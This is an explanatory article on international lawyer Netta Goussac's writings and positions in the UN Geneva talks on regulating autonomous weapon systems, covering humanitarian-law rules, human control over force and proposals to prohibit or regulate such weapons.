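# Netta Goussac's positions in the UN talks on regulating autonomous weapons

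## Who Netta Goussac is and what the Geneva talks are about

Netta Goussac is an Australian international lawyer who specialises in the law of weapons. In 2017 she began taking part in the United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which are weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. They disagree about whether existing law limits AWS well enough or new rules are needed. Goussac first worked on the question as a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the laws of war. Since 2020 she has written about it mainly with colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI),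 an independent research institute on conflict and arms control.

### Career

Goussac earned degrees in arts and law from the University of Western Australia in 2006 and a master's in international law from the Australian National University in 2009, according to the ICRC's author page *Netta Goussac*. From 2007 to 2014 she worked in the Australian government's Office of International Law, where she advised on the use of force, weapons, disarmament and counter-terrorism. Between 2010 and 2013 she took part in negotiating the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms transfers, according to The Lawyer Mag's profile of her later law firm.

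She joined the ICRC in 2014. For three years she was its regional legal adviser in the Pacific, where she helped governments ratify humanitarian treaties and write them into national law. She then moved to the Arms Unit of its Legal Division, where her work included new technologies of warfare and legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon is lawful before using it.

Goussac left the ICRC at least eleven months before 12 May 2021, when it adopted a formal position on AWS that recommended new binding rules. The author note in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report she co-wrote, gives her ICRC years as 2014 to 2020, and a press release of 2 June 2020 already described her as a former ICRC legal adviser (SIPRI, 2020). These dates don't show whether her earlier work at the ICRC contributed to the position.

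She joined SIPRI in 2020 as an Associate Senior Researcher. By March 2023 she was also Special Counsel at Lexbridge, a Canberra firm that practises only public international law and works mostly for governments and multilateral organisations. A later ICRC author page lists both posts. By September 2025 she was a Senior Researcher in SIPRI's programme on the governance of artificial intelligence. SIPRI's publication list for February 2026 includes a report she wrote with Vincent Boulanin on how armed forces should buy military AI.

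### Her texts, and how far they show her own view

Goussac has made most of her arguments about AWS in a handful of SIPRI publications. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, proposed practical measures for keeping human control over an AWS. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) asked what kind and degree of human involvement existing law demands and listed questions for states to answer. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) compared the views of states and experts on what that law permits, prohibits and requires. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) weighed the ways states could proceed, including a treaty. A shorter SIPRI backgrounder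 of February 2025, *Dilemmas in the policy debate on autonomous weapon systems*, described growing dissatisfaction with the CCW and pressure to widen the debate. The September report cites the backgrounder only as the work of Blanchard "et al.", so it is safer to treat it as the view of her SIPRI colleagues than as firm evidence of her own.

Goussac wrote all the longer reports with co-authors, and the reports do not give her employers' official line. Boulanin and colleagues stated in 2020 that their views did not represent those of SIPRI, the ICRC or the funders, and the 2021 and 2023 reports contain similar notices. The funders were governments with a stake in the talks. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for the reports of 2020, 2021 and 2025, and the British Foreign Office paid for the 2023 report.

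A second difficulty is that much of this writing maps other people's opinions. The 2021 report described itself as a mapping exercise. The 2023 report drew on a workshop of 27 legal experts, held under a rule that kept speakers anonymous, and the September 2025 report drew on confidential interviews with diplomats and campaigners. A sentence that begins "states seem to agree" describes an opinion held by states, which Goussac may or may not share. The recommendations are better evidence of her views because they are the authors' own advice to states, given under all their names, though a joint recommendation may be a compromise.

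Fewer statements are hers alone. In the June 2020 press release, she told SIPRI that the type and degree of human control needed "has always been the difficult question", and that the report's measures gave practical guidance for setting limits. The ICRC published a recording from her time there in which she speaks about human control and the accountability gap. She also discussed the 2023 report with her co-author Laura Bruun on the podcast Law and the Future of War, in the episode *What does IHL Permit, Prohibit and Require?*. Her one solo post on the ICRC's law blog, from April 2019, is about legal reviews of AI in weapons. She later wrote about the same subject with the law professor Rain Liivoja on the blog Opinio Juris.

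Papers and statements that the ICRC presented in Geneva while Goussac worked there give the organisation's position. The ICRC submitted *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), for instance, in its own name. A legal adviser who drafts or reads out such a text speaks for her employer, so it would be a mistake to quote it as her personal opinion.

### Why autonomous weapons raise a legal problem

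Suppose an officer launches a weapon that will circle over a valley for two hours and dive on anything whose heat and outline match those of an armoured vehicle. The features that its sensors look for are its target profile. The officer has chosen the valley, the two hours and the profile. After launch, the surroundings trigger the weapon, which strikes when its sensors detect a vehicle that matches the profile. At launch, the officer does not know which vehicle it will strike, exactly when or where it will strike, or who will be nearby.

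Boulanin and colleagues called this the core problem with AWS in 2020. The ICRC, Goussac's former employer, described it in nearly the same words in its 2021 position, so she and the ICRC agree on what the problem is. The same feature makes AWS attractive to militaries. Boulanin and colleagues noted in 2021 that such weapons can react faster than a person and keep working where the enemy has cut communications.

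States have no agreed definition of AWS, but Goussac and her co-authors have used essentially the same one since 2020. It depends on which tasks the machine performs by itself, and a weapon can meet it without using AI. A weapon that needs no human input in normal operation still meets the definition if a human supervisor can override it. Goussac and her co-authors also leave out the word "lethal", which is in the official title of the Geneva talks, because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and a weapon can do harm without killing anyone.

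International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed conflict is fought. Its treaties do not mention AWS, but the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) describes its rules as technology neutral, and states accept that they apply. The rules bind people and the parties to a conflict. Because a machine has no legal duties, the duties fall on the users, meaning anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack with an AWS. The four rules that matter most for the debate are in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. They are also part of customary law, which binds states that never joined the Protocol.

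Distinction is the most basic of them. Parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants gain protection when they are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An object is a military objective only if, in the circumstances at the time, its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A tank usually qualifies, and a farm tractor qualifies while it is hauling shells but not once it goes back to ploughing. The weapon over the valley cannot determine from heat and outline whether the tractor is hauling shells or ploughing, or whether a tank's crew is trying to surrender.

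The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers attacks likely to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. If the officer's target profile also fits lorries and combine harvesters, and both are common in the valley, the launch is probably unlawful even if the weapon hits a tank first. A weapon that could never be aimed at a specific military objective would be unlawful everywhere.

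Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. An attack is forbidden if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so someone has to judge. Attacking a tank on an empty road calls for a different judgement from attacking the same tank beside a clinic, and an officer using an autonomous weapon has to decide without knowing which situation the weapon will encounter.

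The last rule requires precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This last duty is difficult to meet with autonomous weapons, because an officer who cannot see what the weapon is approaching, or cannot recall it, has little chance of stopping the attack if circumstances change.

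These difficulties do not make every AWS unlawful. Bruun and colleagues found that some uses are less likely to be indiscriminate, such as attacks on objects that are military by nature, or attacks in places where no civilians are present. If the officer had sent the same weapon against warships on an empty stretch of sea, most of the difficulties would have been smaller. The disagreement in Geneva is largely about where the legal limits lie between such cases, and who should write them down.

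### The CCW and the Group of Governmental Experts

The CCW opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force in 1983. It is a framework treaty, in which the convention sets out general provisions and separate protocols deal with particular weapons. The existing protocols cover weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. They are based on two general rules of IHL, which prohibit indiscriminate attacks and the use of weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. A treaty on AWS could be another protocol to the CCW.

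The parties to the CCW decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a single objecting state can block a decision. The rule helps to keep major military powers in the talks. Goussac had already seen consensus blocked when she worked on the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty in March 2013, and its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote a few days later.

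Pressure to deal with AWS began outside the CCW. Blanchard and Goussac trace it to 2010, when Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned about lethal robotic technology. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty banning "fully autonomous weapons" in 2012, and Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, urged national moratoriums in 2013. Later that year, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, the CCW parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts, and one took place each year from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017 and also admits states outside the CCW, international organisations and campaign groups.

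In 2018 the group's chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, sorted the proposals on the table into a legally binding instrument, something short of a treaty such as a political declaration, and a clarification of the law as it stands. The group did not choose between them. What it did agree, in 2019, was a set of 11 guiding principles. According to the first four:

- IHL continues to apply fully to all weapon systems, AWS included.
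- Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- The interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of AWS complies with international law.
- States must ensure accountability for developing and using these weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command.

The principles do not bind states, and the group adopted them while leaving open whether to later choose a treaty or something weaker. Under the principles, people remain accountable for what an AWS does. The group did not settle how much those people must know, decide or be able to stop, and it acknowledged in its 2019 report that the type and degree of human involvement needed further clarification.

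Progress after that was slow. In May 2023 the group adopted a report under which states must ensure that these weapons comply with international law throughout their life cycle, as Digital Watch reported in *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. That November the CCW parties gave the group until the end of 2026 to finish its work. Since 2024 the group has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that records the elements on which states provisionally agree. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revises the draft after each reading and has been careful not to say what kind of instrument it might become.

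A parallel discussion developed in New York, where the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AWS in December 2023. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General called for a treaty by 2026, and in May 2025 states held informal consultations that covered human rights and international security, which the Geneva group largely leaves aside. Supporters of the New York talks presented them as a complement to the CCW. Diplomats told Blanchard and Goussac that this was partly to avoid losing a small group of mostly Western states that regard the CCW as the only proper forum.

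By September 2025, 39 CCW parties and three observer states were ready to call the rolling text a sufficient basis for fulfilling the group's mandate. The chair was due to report to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in late 2026, where the parties would have to decide, again by consensus, what to do next.

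## Human control over the use of force

The guiding principles of 2019 did not specify what type and degree of human involvement an AWS requires. SIPRI and the ICRC held a two-day workshop on that question in Stockholm in June 2019. A year later, Boulanin and colleagues answered it in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the fullest treatment of human control that Goussac has co-authored. In the report, human control means the measures that let users foresee and limit what an AWS does in an attack, and make the judgements that law and ethics require of them.

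They gave three reasons for starting from human control rather than from a definition of the technology. The idea already had wide support in the GGE, whatever words states used for it. It was practical, because a definition tied to today's machines goes out of date, while a requirement on people still applies to whatever engineers build next. It also matched the main worry about AWS, that people will lose control over the use of force. Crude machines such as landmines, arguably the oldest autonomous weapons, can cause that loss as well as advanced ones.

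### Three difficulties in applying the law

IHL rules on attacks require value judgements, but an AWS works from measurements. Boulanin and colleagues call this the "numbers" challenge. It is clearest in proportionality, because no formula sets how many civilian deaths are acceptable for destroying a radar. Software can help estimate how many people a blast would hurt, but many experts agree that the estimate only informs the judgement, which a person still has to make.

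Facts also change between the decision and the strike. Engineers program an AWS well before anyone activates it, and the weapon may strike long after activation. A house full of enemy soldiers may be a lawful target at noon but not at two, after the soldiers have left. An officer who launches at noon is assuming that the soldiers will still be there when the weapon strikes. This is the context challenge, and users need some way to ensure that their assumptions stay true while the weapon is active.

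The duty to limit a weapon's effects creates a predictability challenge, because people cannot limit effects they cannot foresee. This applies even to a weapon that follows fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y", since an engineer who knows the rule perfectly may still not know who will be next to the target when x happens. Machine learning makes the effects harder to predict if the software keeps adjusting how it selects targets after activation.

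### When an attack begins

Several of these rules apply specifically to an "attack", so it matters when an attack starts. The timing hardly matters for a rifle, which is fired moments after the decision to shoot, but hours may pass between activating an AWS and the strike.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that the attack begins when the weapon is activated, because from that moment it directly endangers anyone and anything in its area that fits the target profile, even if its sensors have not yet detected them. They draw an analogy to mines, citing a 1982 survey by the International Society of Military Law and the Law of War in which members generally felt that an attack takes place whenever a laid mine directly endangers a person.

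On the rival reading, the attack begins only when the AWS detects or selects a target. This reading has some merit, because only then is there a particular object, at a particular place and time, to which anyone could apply the law. But by then the officer has already released the weapon, and there may be no one watching it. If the attack begins at activation, the officer must be satisfied at launch that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over its whole area and for as long as it is active. The duty to call off an unlawful attack also applies throughout the flight, so it is hard to defend an officer who could monitor the weapon and chooses not to.

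The ICRC took the same starting point in its 2025 position paper and added two arguments. The first is that people must make the legal assessments, and with an AWS they can do so only before activation. The second is that the CCW's own protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. The first argument will seem circular to anyone who thinks a machine could make the assessments, so the second is probably more persuasive.

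The ICRC also treats each engagement of a target as a separate attack. Under this reading, an officer cannot justify a strike that kills many civilians for little gain by pointing to other successes during the same flight. It makes an exception for related strikes, such as those by several loitering weapons on the radars of a single air-defence system. The ICRC acknowledges that others read the law differently.

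### What the user must know and decide

Boulanin and colleagues derived an overall requirement with two parts. The user must have "reasonable certainty" about the effects the AWS will have where it is used, which requires understanding both the weapon and the environment. The user must also exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack, and have enough influence over the weapon to put that judgement into effect.

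A very reliable machine might one day meet the demand for certainty with little human help. But the demand for judgement and intent, which rests on ethics as much as on law, requires a person however good the machine becomes.

The ethical case largely follows the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). One line of argument concerns results (whether an AWS puts civilians at more or less risk), and another concerns process (whether a person decided to kill and can answer for it). On the process view, an AWS separates a person's decision from its consequences in time, space and understanding. It also removes the chance of mercy, because it fires when the data match, even where a soldier might have spared a lawful target. A strict version of this view would rule out AWS altogether, except perhaps against unoccupied military targets such as missiles. Boulanin and colleagues did not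 go that far. They thought that measures to reduce unpredictability could also address some of the concerns about process.

In 2021 Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac wrote that lawful use of an autonomous weapon "arguably" requires users to be able to foresee whether it would break the rules on weapons, manage it so that attacks respect the rules on the conduct of hostilities, and trace its effects back to particular people. The third condition makes explicit that somebody can be held to account, which the 2020 requirement mentioned only as a purpose of human judgement.

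### Three kinds of control

Users can meet the requirement by controlling the weapon's parameters, its environment and their own interaction with it. Militaries already do all three with existing autonomous weapon systems.

Control over the weapon's parameters covers the type of target, the area and duration of operation, the number and type of munitions, and fail-safe mechanisms that switch the weapon off if it malfunctions or strays. Users can also add schools and hospitals to a no-strike list. A narrow target profile helps, but it does not account for how someone is using an object.

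Control over the environment means keeping civilians away from the weapon. A force can declare and enforce an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, and it can put up barriers and warning signs on land. But fences and signs around minefields failed to protect civilians well enough, and many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

Control through human–machine interaction means that a person supervises the AWS and can intervene or deactivate it. Engineers call this having a human "on the loop". A human who actively controls the selection of each target and the use of force against it is "in the loop", and the weapon is then remote-controlled, not an AWS. But if an operator rubber-stamps targets that a machine proposes, Boulanin and colleagues regard the system as an AWS "masquerading" as a remote-controlled weapon.

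They expected users to need all three kinds of control in most foreseeable situations, in varying proportions. For instance, if an enemy can jam the radio link, supervision becomes unreliable, so the limits on targets and duration have to be tighter. Weapons that target people would probably need close human involvement everywhere, because a soldier can suddenly surrender or be wounded.

### Why good design and a supervisor are not enough

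Some accounts extend human control across a weapon's whole life, from early research to the assessment after an attack. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted design, testing and training among the essential components of such control, alongside informed decisions by operators and enough information to judge whether an action is lawful. Boulanin and colleagues agreed that the early stages matter, since an operator can use a stop button only if the weapon was built with one, but they objected to giving every stage equal weight. They argued that earlier human involvement cannot replace control at the point of use, because an engineer who sets a target profile cannot know who will be in a particular street years later, and the law puts the judgement on those who plan, decide on and carry out the attack. Asaro, speaking for the International Committee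 for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of AWS, likewise told delegates at the Geneva talks to look first at what the operator must do when choosing and attacking targets.

Supervision at the point of use is also unreliable, because people are poor at watching machines that usually work. They trust a reliable system too much and stop checking it. They may ignore a system that has given false alarms, even when it is right. In an emergency, someone who has been idle for hours may not grasp the situation in time. Boulanin and colleagues linked this last failure to two incidents in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence systems fired on friendly forces. The commander in charge afterwards asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

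One remedy is more people. Boulanin and colleagues took up a staffing formula from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Nh is the number of humans needed, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads on them. The extra person is a safety officer. Three drones with one payload each would need 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 people. Each further drone of this kind needs two more, which removes much of the staff savings that make autonomy attractive. The formula is a guide to safe operation and has no legal force. Extra staff can also make it less clear who is responsible, as Boulanin and colleagues warned, so each person needs a defined role. They also recommended continuous training and screens that keep operators mentally involved.

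### Two constructed cases

Suppose a warship under attack switches on a system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The crew has declared an exclusion zone, warned civilian ships and aircraft to stay out, and is checking the area by radar. The target profile covers only small objects approaching at missile speed, and the system stays on for twenty minutes.

Almost everything the captain assumes when activating the system will still be true when it fires. The target is a missile, so it is military by nature, has nobody on board and cannot surrender. The captain has decided to use force against a known attack and can foresee its effects fairly well. Supervision is the weak point, because an operator has only seconds to stop a mistaken shot. Boulanin and colleagues wrote that where people are too slow, tighter limits on targets and surroundings must compensate. The case therefore meets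 the standard only as long as the zone stays clear of other aircraft, such as a stray airliner or a returning friendly plane.

The ICRC (2026) says that militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under supervision. It also warns that militaries are loosening these constraints.

Suppose a brigade sends a loitering weapon over a town for four hours to destroy enemy supply lorries. The weapon selects targets by a heat signature and outline that bakers' vans and ambulances may share. The commander cannot clear the town or know at launch which vehicles will be on which streets in the third hour. A lorry that carried shells in the morning may carry refugees in the afternoon. The commander cannot weigh the expected civilian harm against the advantage of a strike whose time and place are unknown, and the launch fails both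 parts of the requirement.

The commander could try to repair the plan by limiting the weapon to tanks, cutting the attack from four hours to ten minutes, and confining it to one road watched by a reconnaissance drone. An operator could watch live video and be able to stop each strike, and the weapon could shut itself off if the enemy jams the link. These changes help, though people may still be standing beside a tank. If the operator properly examines and approves every target, the weapon is effectively remote-controlled. The scheme therefore allows either a much narrower autonomous attack or an attack that is no longer autonomous.

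It is less helpful between these extremes, because Boulanin and colleagues put no figure on "reasonable certainty". One careful officer might accept thirty minutes against tanks in thinly populated farmland, and another might not. Workshop participants considered fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and found that probably no single combination of measures suits them all.

### Could better technology remove the need for control?

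At the workshop, some experts argued that engineers could one day overcome all three challenges. Boulanin and colleagues illustrate this view with the work of the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher. On this view, technology is the only limit to autonomy. A more sophisticated weapon can take on more tasks, so its user needs less control during the attack, but would still have to choose the weapon carefully and take feasible precautions.

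The objection has become stronger since 2020. Boulanin and colleagues illustrated the limits of computer vision with a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank, and wrote that software could not understand why the onlookers were smiling. AI models can now explain jokes of that kind. Recognising a surrender through smoke, when an enemy is trying to deceive the sensors, is harder, but an argument based on what machines cannot see may keep getting weaker.

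Other experts at the workshop replied with an argument that depends less on the state of technology. They held that IHL requires the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgements, whatever the weapon can do. Proportionality supports their view, because proving that a machine judges it correctly would require a set of correct answers, and the law provides none in numerical form. Even with better sensors, an officer at launch does not know which vehicle the weapon will encounter. A defender of the technology can answer that the officer need not know, provided the weapon reliably strikes only lawful targets. The main disagreement is over whether a lawful result is enough or a person must have made the judgement behind it.

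In Boulanin and colleagues' account, both camps accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum. That agreement may not last, because those who trust in technology accept the controls only until machines improve. The report's own findings lean towards the other camp. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that humans must retain control and judgement over force in specific attacks, and they advised states to concentrate on human obligations rather than "technological fixes".

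### What Goussac has said alone

Goussac had been firmer when writing alone. In *Safety net or tangled web* (2019), a post on the ICRC's law blog, she called human control "inherently required by the rules of IHL" and wrote that an AI weapon beyond it "would be unlawful by its very nature". This places her among those who base the limit on law rather than technology. Weapons reviewers may have to reject a weapon, or restrict its autonomy, if it would prevent users from making the judgements that IHL requires. She did not claim to know how much control is enough, and called the minimum level of predictability a crucial question to which IHL gives no clear answers.

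The post is good evidence of her view, but not of a view independent of the ICRC, where she was a legal adviser at the time. Her statement that humans apply the law and must respect it is almost identical to a remark by Kathleen Lawand, then head of the ICRC's arms unit, in an ICRC news release. Goussac had already discussed human control in a recorded ICRC interview in December 2017. The interview also covers the accountability gap, the risk that nobody is held accountable for unlawful harm caused by an AWS.

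### Control, judgement or involvement

States and campaigners use several terms for the role people must keep in the use of force. Boulanin and colleagues listed "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgement" and "sufficient level of human involvement", and thought that all three terms reflect the need for some human control over force in specific attacks. In their view, the real disagreement is about how and when people should exercise that control.

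"Meaningful human control" is the phrase campaigners use. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 160 organisations when Verdict reported on the 2020 study, wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons to keep such control over "targeting and attack decisions". In *What Makes Human Control Over Weapons 'Meaningful'?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) wrote that the phrase has a "constructive ambiguity" that makes dialogue easier and lets states avoid arguing over where autonomy begins. But because the phrase is ambiguous, someone still has to specify what "meaningful" requires.

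"Appropriate levels of human judgement" comes from the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. The American think tank CNAS (2021) used similar language in principles meant to "preserve human judgment and responsibility over the use of force". This wording leaves commanders more freedom than "control" does. A commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, and have no influence over the weapon afterwards, which could hardly be called control. The terms are therefore less interchangeable than Boulanin and colleagues suggested. Their requirement is closer to the campaigners' phrase, because it includes effective influence over the weapon as well as judgement.

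Many states have avoided the choice. In October 2022, 70 states jointly told the UN General Assembly that people must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement", wording that the ICRC quotes in its 2025 paper.

Campaigners also want to write "meaningful human control" into law. Frank Sauer, a political scientist and member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues for a binding obligation to retain it. In *Stepping back from the brink*, he explains that this is difficult in the CCW partly because it requires new diplomatic language. Boulanin and colleagues left open whether states should adopt binding rules, standards or best practices. They doubted that states could usefully write the criteria for human control in technical detail. They expected limits to work better if they applied to specific types of AWS and to how, where and under what supervision people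 use them.

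## What to prohibit and what to regulate

A growing number of states want to set such limits through a two-tier approach. The first tier would list the types and uses of AWS that are unlawful in all circumstances, and the second would set limits and requirements for developing and using all other AWS. Blanchard and Goussac note that this structure is common in arms control and count it among the points on which states have some common ground. States already treat mines in much this way. Most have banned anti-personnel mines, while anti-vehicle mines remain lawful within limits.

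Governments that agree on the two-tier structure may still disagree about whether to have a treaty. Blanchard and Goussac point out that two tiers suit a text that describes existing law just as well as one that creates new rules. For example, both opponents and supporters of a treaty could accept a prohibition on AWS that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Opponents could accept it because IHL already forbids such weapons, and supporters could accept it as a start. They would disagree if someone proposed prohibiting a weapon that existing law does not clearly forbid, such as one that searches for and attacks soldiers.

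### What existing law puts in each tier

How much the tiers could contain without new law depends on what IHL already permits, prohibits and requires. To examine those three questions, Bruun and colleagues drew on states' submissions in the GGE and a workshop in Stockholm on 10 and 11 November 2022. The 27 legal experts who attended came from governments, international organisations and universities. They held a wide range of views, but some smaller governments could not spare a legal adviser, and the discussion was only in English. Agreement among the experts shows where lawyers may be converging, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among states.

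The experts found nothing in treaties or customary law that stops people from relying on autonomous functions to inform, support and partly carry out their decisions, but they thought this reliance has limits. Besides the familiar points about legal duties, accountability and value judgements, some argued that unlimited reliance might breach the Martens Clause, which refers to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience".

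The experts disagreed about the Martens Clause, but most of them agreed on a narrower example, the IHL presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Engineers might program a weapon to hold fire when its data are doubtful, but most of the experts thought this could only be an extra safeguard on top of a person's judgement.

The United States and the United Kingdom read the rules more permissively. In papers from 2019 to 2022, they argued that people can exercise their judgement well before a strike if the technology and circumstances allow. Some participants likewise thought that today's limits on reliance are technical rather than legal.

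### One tank or any tank

Both camps accept that IHL forbids an AWS that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, but they disagree about how specific the objective has to be.

Suppose one commander sees an enemy tank at a crossroads and launches a weapon to destroy it. Another knows only that there are tanks somewhere in a large forest, and launches a weapon that will strike any tank it finds. Lawyers have traditionally taken "a specific military objective" to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified. On that reading, the second commander has not directed the attack at a specific objective. Some experts at the workshop read the phrase more broadly, and would count a class of objects, such as enemy tanks, as specific enough.

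Others objected that IHL forbids treating several separate military objectives as one. The rule they cited concerns bombardment of towns, villages and similar concentrations of civilians, so the objection is stronger against a weapon searching a suburb than against one searching an empty forest. The narrow reading would also rule out a great deal, including warships' missile-defence systems, which fire at whichever missile arrives.

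The broad reading is more practical, but it needs a limit, because a class could otherwise be as wide as "any vehicle the enemy might use". Most of the experts thought an AWS could identify tanks and other objects that are military by nature more reliably than objects such as bridges. Bruun and colleagues left states to decide how general a target profile may be.

### How much must a user foresee?

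All the participants seemed to agree that IHL forbids a "predictably unpredictable" weapon, such as one that attacks everything that moves. They agreed on little else. A handful thought that a weapon that keeps learning after activation is inherently indiscriminate, because nobody can assess it properly beforehand. A few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if the learning capability had been tested and reviewed before deployment.

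Unpredictability is a difficult basis for a ban because IHL sets no standard for it. No rule sets a maximum failure rate or specifies whether a user must know only what kind of target the weapon will strike or also when and where. The United States has argued that a commander need not know about a particular target when activating the weapon, and that some uncertainty about time and place is acceptable if the weapon stays within its target profile and a set area. The acceptable level may also vary with the surroundings, since a weapon that is too erratic for a town may be safe enough over open sea.

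Several experts therefore thought that the rule against using a weapon indiscriminately does more to constrain autonomous weapons than the rule against inherently indiscriminate weapons. If they are right, existing law bans only a few designs, and most of the disputed cases would fall under the limits on use, where legality depends on the circumstances.

Those limits are based on a duty to reasonably foresee and limit the weapon's effects. The experts thought users should know what the weapon might strike, what would trigger it, how the surroundings could affect it, when they could intervene, what affects whether the attack is lawful, and how the weapon might go wrong. They did not expect users to understand the software in depth.

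IHL does not demand certainty either. Some states and experts wanted users to be "reasonably" or "sufficiently" certain of the effects, while the United States asked for a good-faith assessment of the available information. The difference matters when information is poor, because a commander can assess a blurred image in good faith and still be far from certain. The standard also affects how a mistake is judged afterwards. States and experts seemed to agree that an unintended strike does not violate IHL if nobody intended or foresaw the malfunction and the attacker had taken enough care, but they had not settled how much care is enough.

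They also disagreed about whether users must be able to stop an AWS. Some thought the duty to cancel an unlawful attack means developers must make this possible. Others thought a weapon that users can't stop could still be lawful in limited circumstances. Germany argued in 2020 that a weapon could, if necessary, deactivate itself.

### Working through scenarios

Bruun and colleagues recommended that states work through scenarios that combine different weapons, targets and surroundings, because they concluded that arguing about these rules in the abstract would make little progress. States could start with the tanks in the forest, then replace the tanks with supply lorries, move the attack to a town, or remove the operator's ability to recall the weapon. At each step, states would explain whether the attack is lawful, what each person involved must know, and whether any objection comes from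 law, ethics or policy.

This is sensible advice, because governments that disagree about the word "specific" may still agree about most actual attacks. But a scenario cannot settle whether a lawful result is enough or whether a person must also have made the judgement behind it.

The 2021 SIPRI report by Boulanin and colleagues had already identified this underlying dispute. To help states set out their positions, it listed questions about who must follow each rule, what the rule requires, and when and where it applies.

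### The ICRC's recommendations

The ICRC did not wait for states to settle these questions. On 12 May 2021 it recommended new legally binding rules that would:

- prohibit unpredictable AWS, meaning those designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects;
- prohibit AWS designed or used to apply force against people; and
- regulate all other AWS by limiting their targets, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which people use them, and by requiring effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate them in time.

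The limits on other AWS closely match the three kinds of control that Goussac and her co-authors proposed in 2020. The ICRC's background paper, ICRC (2021), cites their report several times in its notes.

The ICRC's prohibitions go further than the 2020 controls, which, according to Verdict, were meant to "help reduce or at least compensate for the unpredictability" of AWS. The ICRC would ban any weapon whose effects are too unpredictable, even if its users took steps to compensate. The 2020 report found only that ethical concerns "appear to be heightened" when AWS target people. The ICRC quoted that sentence in its notes and turned the concern into a proposed ban. It also asked for binding law, whereas the 2020 report had left the form of the limits open.

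These further steps were the ICRC's own, and Goussac's co-authorship of the 2020 report does not show that she endorses them. The main recommendations in the SIPRI reports she co-wrote in 2021, 2023 and 2025 include neither ban. In the 2023 report, she and her co-authors presented the ICRC's position as one view among several.

Paul Scharre, then director of studies at CNAS, thought the ICRC's position combined the campaigners' ideas with the US emphasis on existing law. He told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to be guided by it.

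### Should states ban AWS that target people?

In its 2025 paper the ICRC gave detailed legal reasons for this ban. Surrender is hard to recognise, partly because there is no agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, but Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may look much the same to a sensor as one raising it to fire. Civilians are just as hard to classify. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for private gain.

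The ICRC added that if such weapons cannot recognise people who are surrendering or defenceless, using them in swarms could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which IHL forbids. It had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which AWS could target people without a significant risk of IHL violations.

Bruun and colleagues recorded the main objection, that machines may one day recognise surrender at least as well as people do. The ban is easier to defend on ethical grounds, which the ICRC also invokes, but states that reject those grounds have no legal reason to accept the ban.

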